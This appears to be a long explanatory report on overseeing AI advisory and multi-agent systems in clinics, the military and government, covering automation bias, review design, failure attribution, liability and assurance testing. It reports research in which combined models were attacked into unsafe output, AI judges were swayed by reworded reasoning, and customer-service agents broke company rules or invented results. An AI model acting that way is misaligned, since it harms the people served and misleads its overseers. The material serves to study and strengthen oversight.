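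Attempts to reduce the bias have had modest success. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Everyone could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its six recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing how far to trust the recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped.

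It may also help if people form their own view before seeing an AI's recommendation. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to the recommendation when they saw it first. Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

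All this evidence comes from artificial conditions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence uses written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations. The planted errors are also far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate, which might make physicians more suspicious or more often wrong.

One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is more reassuring. It compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish them, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot. But similar notes don't show whether the physicians would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

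#### Soldiers

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

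In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9 per cent of the time. Defense One (2026) reported that cadets were less than half as likely to do so. Cadets also behaved roughly as careful reviewers should, switching more often when the researchers said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of the time) than when testing was unfinished (4.6 per cent).

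Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference between the groups, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets resisted bad advice mainly because they could do the task. In the practice rounds, they classified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The public classified 52 per cent correctly, which is hardly better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

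*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the researchers complained that people often claim without empirical evidence that automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, affects targeting.

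The complaint is fair, but people can be averse to a system without overseeing it well. The experiments compared people's willingness to approve strikes recommended by a machine with their willingness to approve strikes recommended by human intelligence officers, but did not measure whether they could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Adding explanations made participants less averse to the system, which is an improvement only if its recommendations are good.

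Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

None of these experiments tested advice from a group of agents. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, so they may well defer more to a recommendation that merges several agents' work than to one from a single chatbot.

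### g-AMIE: a design built around review

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed around human review, whereas most advisory systems add review to an existing product. The system, a research prototype called g-AMIE (for "guardrailed"), is a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician.

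It has three agents, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash:

1. A dialogue agent takes the patient's history, forms a provisional differential diagnosis and asks questions to test it. It then summarises what the patient said and invites corrections.
2. A guardrail agent reads every reply before the patient does. If it detects a diagnosis or a recommendation meant for this patient, it rewrites the reply, up to three times.
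3. After the conversation, a third agent writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

The overseeing physician later reviews the case on a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient hears no diagnosis before this review. Because the patient isn't waiting in the room, the physician can choose when to do it.

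Vedadi and colleagues tested the design on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write up the case. Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience then reviewed the files without knowing who had done the interview, and another group of physicians rated the results.

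| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

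Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40 per cent less time than conducting a full consultation by text. However, the comparison was not randomised, because the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study. Overseers also spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's files than on those prepared by human interviewers, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much wordier.

The overseers' review worked less well than the headline results suggest. The independent physicians thought the overseer had failed to edit g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43.3 per cent of cases. In one file, the note did not mention that the patient might need to go to hospital. Overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13.

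Perhaps the overseers were worse diagnosticians than the system they were correcting. That would fit the randomised trials that *AI Consilium* summarises, in which physicians working with a language model did not reliably beat the model alone. The independent raters may also have disagreed with the overseers on questions where good doctors differ. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the overseers had no special training for the task and wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient.

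The overseers were better at correcting facts. g-AMIE sometimes invented or lost details, at about the same rate as the human interviewers. In one case, it missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Interviews and case reviews indicated that overseers could consistently correct such mistakes, and they could check the note against the transcript beside it. It might be sensible for the physician to verify facts, urgency and the patient's circumstances first, and to overrule the diagnosis only for a stated reason.

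Google's parent company funded the study and employed its authors. The comparison also favours g-AMIE somewhat, because physicians normally give advice as they go and had never practised holding it back. One weakness of the screen is that it shows the AI's diagnosis before the physician has committed to one. Showing only the transcript at first would probably reduce deference but save less time.

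### Measuring whether people catch errors

The overseers' 93.3 per cent acceptance rate could have meant that g-AMIE was excellent or that nobody was checking its work, and any approval rate is ambiguous in this way.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 18 of the wrong ones and ten good ones, and so approves 97.2 per cent. A reviewer who clicks "approve" every time approves 100 per cent. The two rates look similar, but the first reviewer let through two errors and the second let through all 20. A third reviewer who rejects 28 recommendations at random also approves 97.2 per cent, but on average catches fewer than one error.

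Richard and colleagues want organisations to record the reasons for each rejection, which would expose the third reviewer. Someone else can verify a reason such as "The sighting is nine hours old". The organisation should also find out later which rejections were correct, because reviewers who reject too much good advice also cause harm.

Reasons for rejection don't cover the errors that everybody missed, so the organisation can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter version, in which people record their own judgement before seeing the advice. If someone then abandons a correct judgement for wrong advice, that is clear evidence of automation bias.

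Estimating reviewers' detection rate precisely takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the estimated rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. With 120 caught out of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. The errors also have to resemble real ones, since a misspelt drug name tests very little, and they must never lead to action. A hospital could mix old cases into the queue, but false targets should be kept out of live targeting systems and used only in exercises.

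The choice of denominator can make the same result look trivial or worrying. In a trial of AI assistance for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counted 12 observations in which a pathologist adopted the AI's error, or 0.2 per cent of 5,264. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so pathologists were misled in 10 per cent of the cases where it made an error.

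Time per case is the easiest measure of how carefully people review to collect, but also the weakest. A reviewer who approves a recommendation after eight seconds has not read a source that takes a minute to read, but one who takes three minutes may have read it or may have been doing something else.

### AI agents as reviewers

An AI reviewer can check 120 recommendations an hour without tiring, and g-AMIE's guardrail agent shows how one can fit into a system. The agent has a narrow job and a written definition of what to look for. Even so, independent raters thought some individual advice got through in 10 per cent of conversations, though none of it was definite. People also disagree about what counts as individual advice. Three human raters who labelled replies from earlier conversations agreed on 80 per cent of them.

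The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues also came from AI reviewers. It averaged ratings from three language models of different families, and it probably contributed to the physicians' higher scores. But the test favoured the reviewers, because the researchers had inserted the errors deliberately and the three models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. Other models are more likely to share an error that ChatGPT makes by itself, for the same reasons that agents' errors are correlated in general.

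AI reviewers can be deferential too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a pilot test in which an agent had to defend or revise its reading of an image after receiving a false finding. Its response depended on who had supposedly supplied the finding. Such a reviewer might approve an error because it appears to come from a senior radiologist.

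An AI reviewer could still help the two overworked reviewers from the earlier example. Suppose six of the 120 recommendations each hour are wrong, and the AI reviewer flags 24 as doubtful. The two people can spend three minutes on each flagged recommendation, which takes 72 of their combined 120 minutes. If the flags include five of the six errors, this is far better than spending one minute on every recommendation.

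But if the AI reviewer shares a blind spot with the agents, it may flag only three of the errors and leave three among the 96 recommendations it passed. The human reviewers should therefore spend the remaining 48 minutes of each hour checking 16 of those 96, chosen at random. They would find an error about once every two hours, or four in an eight-hour shift. Most of the missed errors would still get through, but the human reviewers would know by the end of the day that the AI was missing them.

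## Who answers for harm

Some wrong outputs will get past every reviewer and hurt someone. People then ask who was responsible, but "responsible" has at least four meanings. In the warfarin example, suppose the record agent misses the blood thinner another clinic prescribed, the doctor prescribes the antibiotic, and the patient has a serious bleed.

- Something *caused* the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The agent's omission did, but so did the doctor's prescription and perhaps the other clinic's failure to send its records.
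- A person is *to blame* if they acted wrongly and had enough knowledge and control to act otherwise. The doctor may not be to blame if the list of medicines looked complete and she had no reason to doubt it.
- An identified person or body is *accountable* if it has a duty to explain the outcome and bear its consequences. The hospital's medical director could owe the patient an explanation without having done anything wrong.
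- A person or body is *liable* if the law requires it to pay compensation or face a penalty. Some laws require payment without blame.

Causing harm is the only one of these four that can apply to an AI agent. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an AI or make it answer for its actions, so the other three have to fall on people and organisations.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one seems to have had the knowledge and control that blame requires. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would create such gaps:

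1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could know what it would do and could control it.
2. The maker or operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour.
3. So neither of them can fairly bear responsibility for that behaviour, and the machine can't bear it either.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

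His argument concerned machines that changed as they learned, whereas a language model normally stays the same in use. But an agent that chooses its own steps gives the argument a new basis. If Davidovic is right that initiative and interpretation pass from people to such agents, the people in charge lose some control over how the work is done, even if the model doesn't change.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), asking who could answer for an autonomous weapon that did something we would call a war crime. The programmer may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets. The commander sent it into action but did not choose the target, and nobody can punish the weapon. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be answerable for its deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

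This argument can also apply to advisory agents, even when a commander approves each target. Approval gives the commander control over the decision only if the agents have not already determined it.

One reply is that the people who field a system knowingly accept its risks. Suppose a hospital produces AI summaries for 10,000 patients a year and expects one summary in 1,000 to omit a dangerous symptom. The hospital cannot predict which ten or so patients will be affected, but it chose that risk for all of them. It is to blame if the risk was unreasonable or if it skipped a cheap precaution. In the armed forces, it is usually possible to identify who made this choice because, as Richard and colleagues explain, an authority weighs the test results against operational need, cost and schedule before fielding a system.

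Sparrow thought this reply unfair to commanders, because the more autonomous a weapon is, the less its errors have to do with them. That seems right for a lieutenant ordered to use the system, but not for the ministry that bought it. The reply also fails if careful testing showed no sign of the error.

Institutions can also decide in advance who must answer for harm. Richard and colleagues propose that where tests cannot settle how a system will behave, someone should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty and the approval should expire on a set date. This creates accountability, though not blame, and it works only if the person responsible has the power to change or withdraw the system.

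Others reply that human organisations have responsibility gaps too. Before the Minab strike, for example, an analyst's record of changes at the school never reached the main targeting database, though each person may have done their own job adequately. This shows that responsibility gaps are not a special reason to reject AI, but adding more of them could still do harm. Investigators can question a staff officer. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but Reid and colleagues caution that it may not match the strategy the model acted on.

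Together, these replies make the gap in blame much smaller than Matthias suggested, but some of it remains. Victims may care more about whether someone explains what happened, pays for the damage and prevents a repeat, which can all be done without finding a culprit.

### Finding the agent and the step

Three companies might supply the agents in a hospital's system and a fourth the model behind them, while the hospital's own staff write the orchestrator. If the system causes harm, someone has to work out what went wrong before deciding which of them should answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that this becomes harder as systems grow more complex. Sometimes no single agent is faulty. Richard and colleagues observe that some behaviour emerges only in the group as a whole and is hard to attribute to any one part, as in the island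 plan, whose parts were each sound but contradicted one another.

Researchers call this search failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for it, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. They looked for the earliest mistake in each run that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours on this, or 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. Language models did much worse at first, especially at finding the exact step.

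Two later methods help a model follow an error through the record. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how the error spreads from step to step, then looks for the correction that would have prevented the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and selects the earlier steps linked to it by handoffs or repeated content. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by using 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In half of those runs, at least 48 more steps followed the original error.

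| Failed runs and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in the original study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems, error tracing | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems, error tracing | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, all runs, linked steps | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, best result at release | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The linked-steps result came from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was also given the correct answer to each task. Using other models without the answers, Luo and colleagues found the right step in at most 23.6 per cent of LongRCA runs. Always naming the role most often at fault in each group of tasks would have identified the right role in 40.3 per cent of LongRCA runs, so 51.1 per cent is a modest result. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that step scores can depend on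 where in the record the labelled errors tend to fall.

One LongRCA run shows why the task is hard. An agent planning a trip mistook the price of one night's accommodation for the price of two nights. A later check corrected the food and activities budget but left the accommodation error in the total.

People also disagree about where a failure began. Two annotators examining the same LongRCA run named the same role 66.1 per cent of the time and the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) used three annotators for each of 110 failed coding runs, and in 24 of them no two chose the same step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, for example because one expected an agent to search the web first and another thought it could start by writing code. The paper argues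 that models score badly partly because most benchmarks accept only one answer. If this is right, the tools are better than their scores suggest, but a court would still have to choose between several defensible answers.

Some of the disagreement is about duty more than cause. Suppose a second agent was supposed to check the list of medicines and also missed the warfarin. Under LongRCA's rules, the record agent is responsible because it introduced the error. Under the rules in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the checking agent is responsible because the failure was still avoidable until it missed the error. If different companies supplied the two agents, the choice of rule decides which company gets the blame.

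Failures are easier to trace when the records include what the agents received as well as what they produced. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a method found the step at fault in 30.3 per cent of failures when it could read all the agents' inputs and outputs, compared with 17 per cent when it had only the outputs. They also judged that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures could not be reliably attributed from outputs alone. A hospital that buys agents should therefore secure access to their inputs in its contract.

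Complete records are also long. The Who&When runs averaged 22 steps, so at the experts' pace one person would need more than three hours to review a 156-step run. Automatic tools could help that person decide where to look first. But on tasks such as web research, coding and travel planning, they identify the wrong agent in a quarter to a half of failures, which makes them far too inaccurate to prove which supplier should pay.

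### Compensation without blame

The law can spare victims part of this search. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

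Several provisions suit systems with many suppliers. If more than one company is liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

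Under these rules, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its manufacturer, and so does an organisation that develops a product for its own use. A hospital that assembled its own "Best of Breed" team of agents could plausibly count as a manufacturer.

However, a product is defective only if it falls short of the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong output does not automatically meet that test, since no one expects a diagnostic aid to be right every time. The directive protects individuals, not ministries or companies, and does not cover purely financial loss. Manufacturers can usually also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

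The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Negligence therefore remains a matter of national law. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have differed on whether software counts as a product.

### Clinician, hospital and developer

The agents' summary for the man with a torn aorta left out his sudden, tearing pain, and the doctor gave him blood thinners. If he died, his family could sue for negligence. They would have to show that someone who owed him a duty of care fell below the required standard and that this caused his death.

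Negligence law has no separate standard for doctors who rely on AI. In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. Few doctors today would treat chest pain without asking the patient about it, so relying on the AI's summary alone would be hard to defend. Doing so might become acceptable if such summaries proved reliable and most doctors used them. A doctor might then have to justify ignoring a correct warning from the system.

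The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it gave the doctor four minutes per patient or knew that the summaries omitted symptoms. The developer could face a claim under the EU directive, and the doctor's mistake would not reduce any compensation it owed the family. But if the tear would have killed the man even with the right diagnosis, the mistake did not cause his death and the main claims would fail, though the hospital would still owe his family an explanation.

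### Commander, state and contractor

In the island garrison example, the commander chose a missile strike beside a warehouse that an old database entry listed as disused. The strike killed the families sheltering there. The commander bears little blame if the system did not show how old the entry was. Whoever maintained the database is a stronger candidate for blame, and so is whoever accepted a system that could propose strikes based on unchecked information.

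Criminal liability is unlikely. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake rarely qualifies, even if the force broke its duty to take feasible precautions. Commanders can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes that they should have known about, but that rule does not fit an agent's error because software can't commit a crime.

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they act on advice from software. Victims' families would still struggle to get compensation. American law, for instance, bars claims against the government arising from its forces' combat activities in wartime. It also protects contractors from many claims about a product's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. It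 is unclear how this defence would apply to an agent, because nobody writes precise specifications for steps the agent chooses itself.

Because the courts are mostly unavailable, accountability depends on the state's willingness to investigate itself and publish what it finds. The Pentagon's delay in releasing its report on Minab shows how weak this form of accountability can be.

### Official, minister and consultant

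A consultancy prepares advice on the driving charge. Its AI agents turn one resident's guess into a finding that such charges cut traffic by 20 per cent. An official checks the wording but not the source, and the minister adopts the charge. A dialysis patient who has to drive to hospital now pays it three times a week.

Someone harmed by a bad policy probably can't claim compensation, because courts seldom award damages for one. Their main protection may be the duty to give reasons, which requires a public body to explain a decision well enough for the people affected to understand and challenge it. The duty varies between legal systems. EU institutions must state reasons for their legal acts, and American agencies must show a rational connection between the facts and their choice. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and fairness requirements set by the courts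 create one in many situations.

The minister would not meet such a duty by saying "The system recommended it". She has to give a reason that she herself can defend, and if she cites the 20 per cent figure, the patient can ask where it came from. The duty works best before the decision, because an official who expects that question has a reason to trace the figure first. If the source does not exist, a court may set the decision aside and require the minister to make it again.

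The minister answers to parliament, the official to the minister, and the consultancy to the department under its contract. In 2025, Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report that cited works that did not exist. The firm had used a language model to help prepare the report. A refund compensates the department but not anyone harmed by the advice.

### When allies share an orchestrator

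Suppose four allies fight together. Country A's system reports that a building is "clear", meaning clear of air defences. Country B runs the shared orchestrator, which treats "clear" as meaning that no civilians are inside. Country C's system matches a weapon to the target, and a commander from country D approves the strike. Reid and colleagues call a mismatch like the one over "clear" semantic divergence, and it becomes more likely when organisations exchange information without a common vocabulary.

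Country A's report was true by its own definition. Country B can reply that it never agreed to that definition, and country D's commander read only the merged result. Under international law, several states can be responsible for the same wrongful act, and country D is clearly responsible for its commander's strike. But a state that assists another is generally responsible only if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and country A did not know how the others would use its report. Investigators may also lack the records, because each ally will want to keep its sources secret.

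Allies can settle much of this in advance. In the federated arrangements that Reid and colleagues describe, the participants' agreement can cover who is liable and how disputes are resolved. A coalition's agreement should also define critical terms, require each ally to keep its records, and name investigators cleared to read all of them.

NATO's 1951 agreement on forces stationed in one another's countries shows that allies can agree to pay for damage without first agreeing on who was at fault. If nobody can attribute the damage to one ally's forces, the states concerned generally divide the compensation equally. This arrangement excludes war damage, so it does not solve the coalition case.

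### Blaming the nearest person

Assigning responsibility to a person can itself be unjust. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

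In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so some of the blame was hers. They also criticised Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to address the complacency that automation encourages.

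The objection to blaming reviewers is stronger when a reviewer has one minute for a check that takes three. The organisation that set the pace made a proper check impossible, and her approval mainly puts a name on record. But a rule that never blamed reviewers would also excuse those who had enough time and did not check.

A fairer test is whether another competent person with the same screen, workload and authority would probably have caught the error. Planting errors and measuring how often reviewers catch them can provide evidence for this. If reviewers normally catch 60 per cent of errors of that kind, missing one is ordinary performance and the organisation should answer for it, but if they catch 98 per cent, it is reasonable to ask the reviewer what happened.

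## Testing and approval, before and during use

Before an organisation approves a system whose errors it will have to answer for, it needs good reason to believe that those errors will be rare. Engineers set out such reasons in an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two.

### An assurance case for the warfarin system

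Suppose a hospital wants to approve the agents that read a patient's record and write a note before a doctor adds an antibiotic. A very small assurance case might look like this:

- **Claim.** When an adult inpatient's record lists a blood thinner, the note omits it less than 1 per cent of the time.
- **Evidence.** Testers ran the system on the records of 300 patients on blood thinners, picked at random from the previous year. Two pharmacists compared each note with the record and found no omission.
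- **Argument.** Next year's patients will resemble last year's, the hospital will run the same software on the same kind of records, and the pharmacists would have noticed an omission.

A real case would need many more claims, including one about whether the advice in the note is good. But even in this example, accurate evidence can lead to a wrong conclusion. If the hospital takes over a clinic that records medicines by brand name, the 300 results are still true, but they no longer support the claim for that clinic's patients. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part for AI agents. They warn that a system can pass every test its approval process requires without giving anyone good grounds to trust it in use.

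### What 300 clean runs show

If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent. Testers who see no failures can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs.)

Even with this result, a hospital that used the system for 10,000 such patients a year could have up to about 100 omissions. Lowering the limit from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 runs would have raised the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

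The runs also have to be independent. If the testers had used 30 records ten times each, and failures depended mostly on the record, they would in effect have tested only 30 cases, and the limit would be nearly 10 per cent. The runs also have to resemble actual use. Three hundred runs on genuine intelligence reports show very little about what a planning system will do when an enemy plants a false one.

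### What changes after approval

The 1 per cent limit applies only to the system the testers examined. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) includes in that system the model, its instructions, written procedures, tools, permissions and surroundings, because a change to any of them may change the runs. With agents, several of these can change without anyone installing new software.

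Memory is one example. Suppose each of the 300 test runs started with an empty memory. Three months later, the system has stored thousands of notes, and one wrongly records that a patient has stopped taking warfarin. Every later run for that patient may rely on the note, so the runs are no longer independent and the test conditions no longer apply. The version number has not changed, however, and Richard and colleagues point out that current procedures would not require a new test.

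New tools can do the same damage more quickly. Suppose the hospital adds a tool that reads scanned letters from other clinics, and the system needs it for 5 per cent of patients. If the tool misses the blood thinner in one in five of those letters, the overall failure rate reaches 1 per cent even if the system makes no other errors. The 300 runs could not have revealed this because they were done before the tool was added.

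Tools also interact, and ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations. Testers often save effort by covering every pair of tools rather than every combination, assuming that most faults involve only a few factors. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this assumption for multi-agent systems.

An orchestrator may create a subagent that did not exist during testing, and the other agents then receive text unlike anything in the tests. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt with two models that each complied with an attacker less than 3 per cent of the time. An attacker who combined the two got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that a system may be unsafe even when each model in it does well in separate tests, though it involved a deliberate attack and so doesn't show how often ordinary teams of agents fail.

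### Eight assumptions and ten claims

Richard and colleagues looked for problems of this kind across military testing. They screened 26 documents, mostly on American, British and NATO practice, and extracted 240 distinct testing practices. For each, they identified the underlying assumptions about the system and assessed whether those hold for AI agents. They also interviewed a dozen people who work in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation or policy.

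They found eight assumptions in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them. They then proposed ten claims that an assurance case could try to support instead.

| What testers assume | Why agents weaken it | Claims to support instead |
|---|---|---|
| They can specify the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance (three assumptions) | Agents choose their own actions and sources, and can gain new tools | The system has a limited task and setting; testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good-looking answer; software checks dangerous actions against rules first |
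| Repeated runs are comparable, test results stay current and the goal stays fixed (three assumptions) | Small variations build up, memory grows and agents reorder priorities | Testers can tell real change from noise; they can find its cause and judge it; corrections take effect in time |
| Results for the parts are a guide to the whole (one assumption) | Agents depend on text that other agents write during the task | Testers have measured how the group differs from its parts; they can observe messages between agents; they can trace failures; they can detect behaviour that appears only in the group |
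| A person can supervise the system (one assumption) | Agents are opaque, fast and changeable | None proposed |

According to Richard and colleagues, the public record does not support broad claims such as "this planning system is reliable". They think four narrower claims could be supported if the methods behind them mature: the system works within a bounded mission, testers can judge whole trajectories, software enforces certain rules during use, and testers know how much results vary from run to run. This list includes none of the four claims about groups of agents, which is a serious gap for any planning system built from subagents.

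The study is good evidence of gaps in published testing methods, but it can't show how often a system in service would fail. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and testing methods, and ran no experiments. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The documents were all public, so the study may have missed solutions to some of these problems that armed forces already use in secret programmes or informal practice. The researchers also found their interviewees through personal contacts. They left human supervision for later work because studying it requires experiments with people.

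### Limiting the task and checking the whole run

The first remedy is to approve a system for a stated task in a stated setting. Makers of self-driving cars already do this by specifying the roads, speeds and weather a car should handle, then testing a sample of situations within those limits. A hospital could approve its agents for adult inpatients only, and an army could approve a planning system for sea resupply but not for strikes. Limits are harder to set in war because an enemy will try to create conditions the testers left out.

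Even within the limits, testing only one example of each kind of action is risky. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the main force's screening unit an hour before the attack. A tester who classed both as "reassign one unit" might check only the harmless one.

Testers also need to check how an agent reached its result. Huang re-examined 456 published runs from a benchmark in which agents handle telecoms customers' problems. The benchmark checks only the outcome, and it passed 225 of the runs. A program that compared the full record of each run with the company's rules flagged 160 of those 225. In one, an agent restored a line even though it had read that the line's contract had ended. An outcome check would also pass a diagnostic agent that made up a test result but still named the right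 disease.

Some bad decisions break no explicit rule. In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had data left and said so, then sold a top-up that made sense only if the data had run out. Huang added a simple check of whether actions fitted the known facts, and a monitor trained to predict failures early. Together they raised the number of flagged runs from 391 to 407. He does not treat the other 49 runs as compliant, because they have only been shown to pass these particular checks.

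The monitor often agreed with the benchmark, but it was trained on the benchmark's own labels. An assurance case that counted this agreement as independent confirmation would overstate its evidence.

A language model can judge trajectories faster than people can, but it needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which a judge's verdict changed when someone reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to select runs for people to examine, not for certification.

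Running one case many times shows how much the system's recommendations vary. Suppose testers run the island garrison case 20 times with the same model, tools and starting memory. The system recommends searching for the missile launcher first in 17 runs and striking at once in three. A single run would probably have missed the second recommendation. The result also gives a baseline for later tests. If the system recommends an immediate strike in 12 of 20 runs a few months later, its behaviour has probably changed.

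Reid and colleagues recommend testing a group of agents as an assembled system and deliberately breaking parts of it. Testers can disable a subagent, corrupt a message or make two tools give contradictory results, then see whether the fault spreads through the group. Reid and colleagues also advise starting in an isolated environment with few agents and few possible actions, and adding more as confidence grows.

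### Four harmless steps that break a rule

Some rules should hold every time, however well a system performs on average. Runtime verification means checking a system's actions against precise rules while it works. In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues applied it to sequences of actions that look harmless one at a time. In their main example, an agent arranges medical evacuation flights:

1. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft and receives it.
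2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It amends the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free-text description mentions ammunition.
4. It requests permission for the aircraft to cross the line.

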